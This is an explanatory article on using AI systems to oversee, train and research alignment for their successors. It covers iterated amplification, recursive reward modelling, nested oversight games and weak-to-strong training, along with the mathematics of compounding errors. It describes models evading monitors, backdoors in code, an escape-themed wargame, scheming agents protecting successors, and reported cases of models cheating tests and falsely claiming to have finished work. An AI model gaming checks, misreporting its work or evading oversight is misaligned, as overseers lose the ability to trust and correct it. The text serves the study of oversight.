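# Using AI to oversee and build more capable AI: how errors compound and become harder to notice

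## What it means to use AI to oversee or build the next AI

Companies that develop advanced AI increasingly use their existing systems to build the next ones. An AI system can write the code that trains its successor, grade the successor's answers, or research how to make the successor safe. When developers repeat this, the systems form a chain in which each one helps to oversee, train or design the next, more capable one. A step is the move from one system to its successor. Several plans for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, depend on such a chain because their proponents expect AI work to exceed what people can check unaided. An error missed at an early step becomes part of what every later step relies on, and people may understand less of the work with each step.

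### Why people need help to check AI work

To train an AI system, developers need a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A computer can score a game of Go. A person can label an image, or judge whether a car is driving well. For tasks they described as "beyond human scale", neither source works. One person cannot manage the security of a large computer network, or take in enough of it to judge how well an AI system does. Waiting for results is slow, because data on which transit designs succeed in the long run arrives about ten years late.

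A task can end up in this group for several reasons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions machine code (too technical), a folded protein (too complex) and a new gene in an ecosystem (the effects arrive too late). OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives the more ordinary example of finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

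Developers could fall back on a proxy that is easier to measure, but a system that optimises hard for the proxy can break the correlation between the proxy and the real goal. For example, users' reported satisfaction might track the long-term benefit to society reasonably well until a system learns to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The alternative is to give the human evaluator an AI assistant. This is a form of scalable oversight, the term for methods that let a weaker overseer, human or AI, judge the work of a stronger system. Most of these methods assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and compare it to a math puzzle in which finding a round trip that visits every point of a network once can take enormous effort, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede exceptions,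 such as yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer can be as hard as answering the question. They think judging becomes easier again once the user also demands an explanation.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistance helps human overseers. OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments helped even with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. Summaries are a fairly easy test, though, because people can still check them against the source text.

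The other motive is speed. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI labour could speed up work on making AI more capable while work on making it safe still depends on scarce, slow humans. He expects the humans to run out of time unless the safety problem is small.

### Building up the training signal in rounds

In the oldest of these proposals, each system provides the training signal for the next. Christiano and colleagues named their version iterated amplification. A person, $H$, splits a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, $X$, and combines the replies into an answer. The person and the copies form a team, written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. Developers then train $X$ to predict the team's answers directly. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the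 outputs of another model, or of a group of models and people. The improved $X$ rejoins the team, which can now handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The team can be inefficient as long as it does a little better than one copy of $X$ working alone.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the method with network security. A person might divide the job of defending a set of servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. In the first round the model is useless, so the person does the small jobs alone, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. In a late round the person decides how to combine reports that AI systems have written about other AI systems' reports, and no longer reads log lines. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated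 enough model could take over even the choice of subquestions.

Two features of this design matter for errors. No outside measure of a good answer exists; the standard lies entirely in how the person combines the pieces, so there is no score to consult if the standard drifts. And training discards the division into subquestions. The finished model generally reaches its answers by some other route, which means that nobody can check an answer by retracing the steps that a human once laid out. (The 2018 experiments covered only toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person.)

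Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed a month later, follows the same pattern with judgements instead of answers. The user rates an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the agent trains against the reward model. The first agent, $A_1$, learns from the user's unaided ratings. Each later agent $A_k$ learns from ratings that the user makes with help from $A_{k-1}$. Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating whole novels is slow, so an earlier agent summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. The user directly judges simple work, such as a summary, at the first step, but by a late step the user's share of the evaluation is small and coarse, and automated systems fill in the details.

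Leike and colleagues noted that if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the work, the next agent may change that aspect in any direction without affecting its ratings. They suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. They listed whether errors accumulate as an open question. A small mistake in $A_{k-1}$ might cause a larger one in $A_k$, or a well-designed process might dampen it. If developers could bound the accumulation, they could argue for the alignment of the whole series as in mathematical induction, from each agent to the next.

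### Letting each system judge the next

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) defines nested scalable oversight, or nested oversight for short, as a process in which trusted models oversee stronger, untrusted ones, which then become the trusted overseers at the next step. One of the paper's test games illustrates a single step. A stronger model inserts a hidden behaviour into a computer program, and a weaker model, the Guard, inspects the program and decides whether it looks suspicious. In a full chain, a model that passed inspection would then inspect the work of the next, stronger model.

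At the first step, people have to find a trustworthy overseer, and they can still check its work themselves. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors in their experiment were often obvious to humans. At a late step, people could hardly do the same check. Because the oversight fails if any step fails, their confidence in the newest model would depend on every judgment made since the first step.

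Engels and colleagues group iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling with other methods that let weaker systems oversee stronger ones. When tracing mistakes, it still matters whether the overseer is training the next system or judging it, because a faulty training signal changes the system itself, while a faulty verdict changes only what people believe about it. Their games also pit the Guard against a model instructed to evade it. An overseer can also miss honest mistakes, and success rates against an adversary do not directly translate into success rates at catching those.

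### Having each system research how to align the next

In the most ambitious kind of chain, AI does the alignment research itself. Jan Leike, lead author of the recursive reward modelling paper, proposed this in March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. OpenAI adopted the idea that August in a statement by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They thought a solution that works for AI of any capability would probably be very hard to find, so they aimed instead for a system that does alignment research faster and better than people can. That system would help align its successors, and human researchers would shift from producing research to reviewing it. The system would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields, so they expected it to be easier to align than a much smarter one.

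OpenAI also published weaknesses in the plan. Using an AI assistant for evaluation could amplify the assistant's subtle inconsistencies or biases. The least capable model that is useful for alignment research might also be too dangerous to use before it has been aligned, which would leave no safe way to begin.

Carlsmith distinguishes the goal of a minimal viable product from a full hand-off. He uses the first term for AI labour that safely performs alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, though people may still supervise it. In a full hand-off, people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research sound.

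*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since described how such a programme might run. Many instances of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. Their work ends in a safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely Agent N+1 is to be misaligned. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that the capability gap between successive agents stays small enough for each to do the research needed to align the next. If Agent N+1 is going to do research too, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research, as well as the agent's motives.

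Red teaming, for example, is the deliberate search for bad behaviour in a model. Early on, people choose the targets, decide what the results imply and assemble the safety assessment, while agents build test situations and read transcripts. Even then, the agents judge which behaviours to look for and how to interpret ambiguous transcripts. Later, agents invent the measures of alignment as well as running the tests, and they increasingly write the assessment, perhaps using concepts that no human field has used. People still evaluate, steer and allocate resources, but Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

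### Failure without malice

Suppose Agent N has to find out whether Agent N+1 is honest. It writes a thousand test scenarios, all of which happen to resemble exams, and Agent N+1 is honest in exams but not in general. Agent N's report is thorough and its statistics are right, but it wrongly concludes that Agent N+1 is honest. This is a failure of helpfulness, meaning work that appears adequate but falls short of what people needed, with no intent to harm. If no check catches the flaw before the next step relies on the report, the flaw is an undetected error.

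An agent could produce the same report on purpose, to protect a successor that shares its hidden goals. That would be scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a goal that the developers did not intend. Agent N could instead report that it found no trustworthy test, in which case the developers would at least know that they have no evidence. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside to concentrate on the one in which developers fail to align the next agent but are confident that they succeeded. This can happen without scheming, because an agent with no hidden goal can also write the misleading report.

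They see the danger in hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on one model implies about a different, more capable model. Recognising a bus in a photograph does not count, because people can easily judge whether the answer is right, even though the criteria are hard to define.

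The line between honest mistakes and scheming is not always clear. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, according to developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Both behaviors are hard to call honest mistakes. But isolated cheating of this kind is not scheming under Bowkis and colleagues' definition, and it affects a reader who trusts the output in the same way as an innocent error.

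Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that work is hard to evaluate in every field companies want to automate, since this gives them a financial incentive to solve the problem. He thinks this reassurance is limited, because mistakes in other fields may do less harm and because parts of alignment research rest on arguments that no experiment or proof can settle.

### How far developers relied on AI in 2026

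Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution method has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code. Its engineers also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

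Human review of all this code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimated that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Claude therefore writes most of the code and also reviews it. One of the published measures of success also relies on a Claude judge, which rated 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks as successful in May.

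Building a model takes research as well as code. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It rated none of that work as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

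All of these numbers come from the company they describe, which is typical. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR's view was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a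 reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The check was only partly independent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR also warned that its index consists of tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. This is a serious gap here, because easily verified tasks are the ones where people would notice a failure of helpfulness. A faster pace on those tasks is little evidence of the quality of work that is hard to check.

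In its June text, Anthropic considers one possible future in which AI systems design their own successors and people mostly supervise. It writes that the rare misalignment of today's models could then compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". It also describes a hopeful outcome, in which the models might be aligned enough and good enough at research to discover solutions that people have not, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot. Anthropic gives no probability for either outcome, and says developers may be unable to build and verify the tools that would show them which one they were heading towards. The concern of Bowkis and colleagues applies sooner, while people still review the work and sign off on each new system.

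## How small errors add up over a chain of steps

Suppose the people who sign off on each new system are right 99% of the time. The chance that they are right about ten systems in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.90. If they are right 95% of the time, ten in a row comes to about 0.60 and twenty in a row to 0.36. In general, if each step of a chain succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

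$$P(n) = p^n.$$

When failures are rare, multiplying the failure rate of each step by the number of steps gives a good estimate of how often the whole chain fails. A chain of ten steps that each fail 1% of the time fails a little under 10% of the time. For a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.9% of the time.

### What the simple model assumes

The model treats errors as independent, so success at one step does not change the odds of success at the next. Even without independence, multiplying is valid whenever each $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. Independence lets someone measure $p$ on a single step in isolation and reuse it for the whole chain.

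If the steps share a cause of failure, more chains finish without an error than $p^n$ suggests, because the failures are concentrated in fewer chains. For example, if ten steps each fail 5% of the time, the chain succeeds 95% of the time when they all fail together and 50% of the time when no two fail together. The independent model's 60% is near the bottom of that range. However, a shared cause can also make mistakes harder to catch, since a checker with the same blind spot as the system it checks will miss them.

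The model also assumes that errors are never corrected, so one bad step ruins the chain, whether the mistake was a mislabelled example or a wrong verdict on whether the next system is honest. If later systems found and repaired half of the errors before they did any harm, the effective failure rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and a ten-step chain would succeed 78% of the time instead of 60%. But assuming a constant $p$ is optimistic if mistakes become harder to detect as the systems get stronger.

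### Why smaller steps help only up to a point

The value of $p$ surely depends on the size of the step. An overseer has a better chance against a slightly stronger system than against a vastly stronger one, which is the whole reason for building a chain. If $p$ were the same for steps of any size, $p^n$ would imply that developers should use as few steps as possible.

An invented example shows how the two effects trade off. Let $d$ be the capability gap that a step crosses, on a scale where the gaps in the whole chain add up to 1, and let the chance that the step fails be

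$$0.01 + 0.3d^2.$$

The 0.01 is the risk in any handover, however small the gap, from problems such as someone loading the wrong data file or a bug in the evaluation code. The other term grows with the gap. The results for a chain with equal steps are as follows.

| Number of steps | Failure chance per step | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 84% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 88% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 89.5% |
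| 6 | 1.8% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 88% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 81% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 60% |

Going from one step to two removes about half of the risk. After six steps, the gaps are so small that shrinking them further barely reduces the risk, while each extra handover still adds 1%. A chain of fifty steps is riskier than one large step.

The total risk is roughly $0.01n + 0.3/n$, which is smallest when $n$ is the square root of $0.3/0.01$, or about 5.5. Even then, about one chain in ten fails. Better planning of the steps cannot reduce this further, and halving it would require cutting either coefficient to a quarter of its value.

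The benefit of splitting the gap depends heavily on the squared term. If the risk rose only in proportion to the gap, as $0.01 + 0.3d$, two steps would succeed 70.6% of the time against 69% for one, and ten steps only 66%. Splitting a gap helps when large gaps are disproportionately dangerous, and whether they are depends on the task.

### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted their paper in 2025. They had 14 language models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, play four games in nearly every possible pairing. One model played the Guard, which oversees, and the other played the Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight.

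From the share of games that each Guard won against each Houdini, Engels and colleagues computed two ratings for every model, one per role. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

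They then compared these ratings with general capability. As a stand-in for general capability they used each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two chatbots' answers side by side and vote for the better one. They expected skill at any game to follow general capability $g$ in three stretches:

$$E(g) = E_{\min} + \alpha\,\bigl(\min(\max(g,\, g_1),\, g_2) - g_1\bigr).$$

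Here $E(g)$ is the rating in the game and $E_{\min}$ is the lowest it can be. The bracket counts only the capability between two thresholds, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Below $g_1$ a player is too weak to play, so a little more capability changes nothing. Between the two thresholds, each point of general capability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$ there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

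To test the shape, they asked the models to write programs that play a counting game with a known winning strategy. Players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. All three stretches appeared in the results, with some stray points among the weaker models. For the oversight games, they used a standard statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified fitting the flat stretches as well as the slope.

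A chain depends on two such lines, one for Guards and one for Houdinis. If the Guards' line is steeper, oversight gets easier as all models improve. If the Houdinis' line is steeper, the Guards will lose any lead they start with.

### Debate and the other three games

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. One speaks first, and each can read everything said so far. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and decides who won without seeing the article or other text that settles the question. The judge is the Guard, and the debaters are the Houdinis. A weak judge may be unable to check a persuasive claim alone, but the hope is that it can follow a capable opponent's explanation of what is wrong with the claim.

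Engels and colleagues drew 20 questions from each of four existing test sets. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, more capable models made better judges, but more capable debaters did no better than weak ones. The researchers had expected the debater result because the set-up is adversarial, presumably since extra skill helps the debater who is right as well as the one who is wrong. Results on two other sets were similar. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, neither judges nor debaters improved much with capability.

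This is encouraging for oversight, but it depends on the debaters really competing. Two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Some positions may also be easier to argue for than others, whether or not they are true, so an honest contest could still end with the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues left both problems aside.

Mafia is a party game in which five players try to identify one hidden opponent. Guards and Houdinis both improved with capability, but the Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the game of hidden behaviours in programs, the Guards started ahead but the Houdinis improved faster. Wargames is a text simulation in which a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company, and another model decides the outcome. Guards improved with capability there, but Houdinis hardly did.

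### Working out the best number of steps

In nested oversight, each Houdini that loses becomes the Guard in the next game, until the chain reaches the target system. Engels and colleagues therefore calculated the chain's chance of success by multiplying the Guard's chances of winning each game, as in the $p^n$ model, but with the value of $p$ taken from the rating lines.

The simplest case is the one in which a point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. Let $\Delta$ be the capability gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Let $s$ be the Guard's head start, meaning the number of points by which a Guard outrates a Houdini of the same general capability. With $n$ equal steps, each Houdini is $\Delta/n$ more capable than its Guard, so it leads by $\Delta/n - s$ points in the game. This lead is the same at every step, and the chance of winning all $n$ games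 is

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - s)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

A larger $n$ shrinks the Houdini's lead in each game, which helps the Guard, but it also raises the number of games the Guard must win. Suppose the gap is 1000 points and the Guard has a head start of 600. With a single step, the Houdini leads by 400 and the Guard wins 9% of the time. The Guard's chance of winning every game is 41% with two steps, 62% with five or six, and 44% with twenty. As in the invented example, the success rate rises and then falls as steps are added.

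To find the top of the hump, write $q$ for the power of ten in the formula and set the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero. This gives

$$\frac{q}{1+q}\cdot\frac{\Delta \ln 10}{400\,n} = \ln(1+q).$$

The equation has no tidy general solution, so Engels and colleagues tried every $n$ from 1 to 20 by computer. They did solve it for extreme cases. If the Guard's head start is very large, $q$ is close to zero, both $q/(1+q)$ and $\ln(1+q)$ are close to $q$, and the best number of steps is

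$$n^* = \frac{\Delta \ln 10}{400},$$

or about one step for every 174 points of capability. For a gap of 1500 points, this means eight or nine steps.

If the Guard has no head start, the best number of steps is one, because each extra step adds another game that the weaker Guard will lose more often than not. One step is also best when Houdinis are heavily favoured. A chain can therefore extend an advantage that the overseer already has over systems of its own level, but it cannot create one. Where the advantage exists, in some regions that Engels and colleagues mapped, the right number of steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

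### How often the chains would succeed

The results for the four games are much worse than that. Engels and colleagues ran the calculation with the measured lines for each game, choosing the best number of steps each time. The rates below are for a 400-point gap, where people on Chatbot Arena should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | Which role gains more from capability | Chain succeeds at a gap of 400 | Best number of steps as the gap grows |
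|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% | Rises |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% | Two within a middle range, one beyond it |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% | Rises |

These results already use an optimised number of steps, and they generally fall as the gap widens. In a post about an earlier version of the paper, Engels and colleagues wrote that the chance of success approaches zero at a gap of around 1000 points.

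In the final paper, Debate is an exception because it levels off near 50%. However, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% therefore does not show that debate is five times as safe as inspecting code.

Engels and colleagues also considered developers who must pass such a test repeatedly, where any single failure causes a permanent loss of control. The success probabilities then multiply across whole chains as well as across the steps within each chain. Even if each chain failed only 1% of the time, the chance of avoiding every failure would drop to one half after 69 chains.

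### What game scores cannot tell about real oversight

Engels and colleagues measured single games and multiplied the results rather than running a chain. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors compound or fade. No Guard in the experiments had itself come through an earlier round of inspection, so the data don't show how a missed fault affects the next overseer.

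The 14 models span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from 1103 to 1377, so the 400-point results also require extending the fitted lines beyond the tested range, and the 1000-point results require extending them much further. Engels and colleagues assumed that no line flattens out beyond that range. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models far weaker than those of late 2026. Chatbot Arena ratings measure which answers people like, which is an imperfect guide to capability.

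The scoring in Backdoor Code also makes the results harder to interpret. The Houdini loses if its altered program does not work, even if the Guard contributed nothing. Engels and colleagues found that stronger Houdinis did better because they produced more working backdoors. Those backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than working backdoors from weaker models, so the steep Houdini line reflects programming skill more than skill at hiding things. The scoring also does not penalize false alarms, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, even though a real overseer that rejected every new system would be useless.

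Finally, because the Houdinis are adversaries, a 10% success rate means that a chain would hold 10% of the time if each new system were trying to get past its overseer. It does not mean that 90% of real chains would end in a misaligned system. If only one new system in ten had a serious fault and the overseer missed 90% of faults, a faulty system would get through at 9% of steps. That is still bad over a long chain, but the rate depends as much on how often faults arise as on how well the overseer catches them, and the games measure only the overseer's performance.

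### Chains that researchers have trained

The games leave out training. Engels and colleagues suggest that their method could also rate a game that involves training on weak labels, but they did not try it. Other researchers have built short chains in which each model teaches the next. Errors in these chains are a matter of degree, since a student that learns from flawed labels usually ends up somewhat worse than it could have been.

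In 2023, OpenAI researchers published an early test. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is then

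$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" its accuracy when trained on correct answers. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 that the flawed labels cost it nothing. The values were almost always above zero. This tendency of a strong model to outdo the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from is weak-to-strong generalisation.

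Burns and colleagues then tried a chain on chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move. The smallest model taught a larger one, which taught a still larger one, which taught the final student, so three small steps replaced one big one. The chain recovered clearly more of the gap, especially for the largest students. As the student grew relative to its supervisor, accuracy levelled off with a single step but kept rising with the chain.

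The chain helped only a little in preliminary experiments on ordinary language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. It did not help at all on reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

Burns and colleagues have a plausible explanation, which matches the condition in the invented example. In chess, the student recovered a smaller share of the gap between supervisor and student when that gap was wider, so narrowing it could help. On the other tasks, the share recovered stayed about the same or rose as the gap widened. In reward modelling it was typically around 10%, and it almost never exceeded 20% even when supervisor and student were close in size, so dividing a large gap into small steps would not solve the problem. The reward modelling result is the more worrying one for alignment, because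 reward modelling is the only one of these tasks that developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be too easy. Their models were trained on a great deal of human writing in which people perform the tasks well, so the ability was already there to draw out. Future systems may have abilities that no text demonstrates. They may also be much better at imitating human mistakes than these models were at imitating the mistakes of small models.

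Later experiments have mostly found that intermediate models help, but not by much. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a weak model teach a strong one to be harmless while other training data pushed the strong model towards being helpful. This conflict made the strong model less harmless. The researchers counted how many of the resulting errors were in cases that the strong model could handle confidently but its weak supervisor could not, where the supervisor is least able to notice errors.

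Placing one intermediate model between the weak supervisor and the final student, Mistral-7B, raised accuracy and consistently lowered the share of such errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model could handle some cases that the weak one could not, but they describe the benefit as limited. They call these errors deception, but the count shows only where the errors occur, and a student with no strategy could produce the same pattern.

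*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports a similar result with commercial models. A weak model taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then taught GPT-4o mini. The aim was to pass on a style of answering without the weak model's mistakes. Using an intermediate model preserved some of the final student's accuracy, but the student still lost too much.

The most accurate intermediate model is not always the best supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a student filters its supervisor's errors as it learns, absorbing some and ignoring others. A supervisor's value depends on which errors the student absorbs, so the best supervisor for one student may be the wrong choice for another. A developer who chooses each model in a chain by its test score could therefore end up with poor supervisors.

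Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), a team at Johns Hopkins University, tested a longer chain on chess puzzles in *Trust Functions*. They started with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that solves about 7% of the puzzles, and worked up to Qwen3-14B, with each student becoming the next teacher. Without any filtering of the labels, the final model solved 39.1% of the puzzles, compared with 38.1% when it was trained directly on the smallest model's labels. This difference is tiny compared with what Burns and colleagues saw in chess, but the chain had little left to recover, because the model reached only 40.0% when trained on correct answers.

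The chain did much better once the researchers removed doubtful labels at every step. They trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was right, and kept only the answers it rated highest. About 95% of the answers kept from the smallest teacher were correct. With this filter, a single step gave 44.1% from the smallest model and 46.1% from an 8B model, while the full chain gave 48.2%. The chain's lead over a single step from the smallest teacher grew from 1.5 points for the 4B student to 4.1 for the 14B one, so gains can compound over a chain as well as errors. The filtered chain even beat training on correct answers, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected.

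However, the filter has to learn from examples with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for the chain because the website Lichess supplies enough solved puzzles to train a new filter for each teacher. In single-step tests, a filter trained on one set of maths problems still worked on a harder set, which suggests that developers might train filters on problems they can check and use them on similar problems they can't check. But the filters worked less well on a different kind of task, and a task that is hard to supervise has no solved examples for training a new filter.

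## What gets lost when a task is divided among AI helpers

In the chess experiments, a single model supplied each label, so a wrong label meant that the model had got the puzzle wrong. In iterated amplification, a team supplies each label, and the label can be wrong even when every member has answered its own question correctly.

### One round of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues sketch a round in which someone has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. The person asks copies of the current model which design would be more useful, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with either. The person can split each question again, for example by dividing the cost question into construction, maintenance and the effects on the city.

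Splitting a task can itself introduce errors. If the person forgets to ask about something, no copy will look into it. A split can also separate questions that depend on each other. Suppose the copy that estimates costs assumes trains stop at midnight, while the copy that judges usefulness assumes they run all night. Each answer is right on its own assumption, but together they describe a system nobody has proposed. The person will notice only if the copies happen to mention the timetable in their answers.

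Some of the copies' answers will also contain ordinary mistakes. The person then has to weigh the answers against each other, which takes both facts and value judgements, such as how much to pay for a more reliable service.

People are too slow to split every training question and combine the answers, so a second model, $H'$, learns to imitate how a person does this and produces the training data instead. Both $H'$ and the main model, $X$, copy imperfectly. In the 2018 experiments, $X$ was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and this slightly worse $X$ supplies the helpers for the next round.

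### Tests on puzzles with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five problems that a computer can solve exactly. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and must find where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To answer a question about 32 shuffles, the program that stood in for the person queried $X$ for the item's position after 16 shuffles, then for where an item in that position would be after another 16.

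It is easy to see how errors could grow here. Suppose that distillation adds an error of 0.1% each time. $X$ then gets 0.1% of the questions about two or three shuffles wrong. A question about four to seven shuffles relies on two such answers, so the team errs about 0.2% of the time and $X$, after copying the team, about 0.3%. Writing $e_d$ for the error at level $d$ and $\delta$ for what distillation adds,

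$$e_{d+1} \approx 2e_d + \delta,$$

which comes to 3.1% for questions about 32 to 63 shuffles. Christiano and colleagues observed the same pattern in their experiments: the team was slightly less accurate at each level than $X$ was at the level below.

The method still learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of solved examples for ordinary training.

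But the set-up removed most of the ways to fail. The program never split a question badly, and the smallest questions went to a lookup that was always right. Some of the splits also included error checks. For finding the shortest path through a network, the program compared the suggested next point with a second candidate, threw out any candidate that was not a neighbour, and asked which remaining candidate was closer to the goal. If the answers contradicted each other, it could return a question mark instead of guessing. The experiments show that repeated copying need not ruin the answers when the division is perfect. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they provide no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

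### Outvoting a helper's mistakes

An answer that depends on many helpers all being right is as fragile as one that depends on a long chain of steps. Paul Christiano saw early on that this could make the whole approach fail. To offset it, he proposed asking several helpers the same question and combining their answers, which he called reliability amplification.

The simplest version is a majority vote. If three independent helpers each err with probability $\varepsilon$, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which happens with probability

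$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3.$$

For helpers who each err 10% of the time, this is 2.7% plus 0.1%, or 2.8%. Five such helpers bring the error below 1%.

A vote helps only on questions that the helpers usually get right. Suppose the helpers are perfect on seven questions out of eight but wrong 80% of the time on the eighth. They still err 10% of the time on average, but voting raises this to 11.2%, because the majority is wrong more often than a single helper on the difficult questions. Christiano mainly had a different failure in mind, a rare lapse that any helper could make on any question.

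Voting is also harder on open-ended questions, because three helpers may give three different good answers, leaving no majority. In Christiano's fuller version, the three helpers talk for a while, each proposes an answer, and each then approves the proposals it finds acceptable. This depends on sound helpers recognising sound proposals. If 99 of 100 possible answers are good, and helpers pick among them at random and cannot tell which one is bad, voting cannot get the error rate below 1%. Long plans are harder still, because three helpers may each begin a different good plan, and once the team has chosen one, the other two helpers may not understand it well enough to take over if its author fails.

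For the scheme to work over many rounds, amplification has to remove more error than distillation adds. Suppose each question splits into five parts, three helpers vote on each part, and distillation adds an error of $\delta$. For small errors, the model's error after the next round is roughly

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \approx 5 \times 3\varepsilon^2 + \delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 1%, a model that starts with an error of 4% improves until it levels off at about 1.2%, but a model that starts at 7% gets worse every round. With $\delta$ at 2%, no starting point is safe. Even a model that starts at 2% passes 5% within ten rounds and keeps getting worse. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small change in the quality of distillation can determine whether errors shrink or keep growing.

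Voting also means that this team needs fifteen helpers to do the work of five, and that helpers spend time comparing proposals instead of working on the problem. Christiano hoped the other parts of the process would add ability faster than voting used it up, which he called plausible but not certain.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

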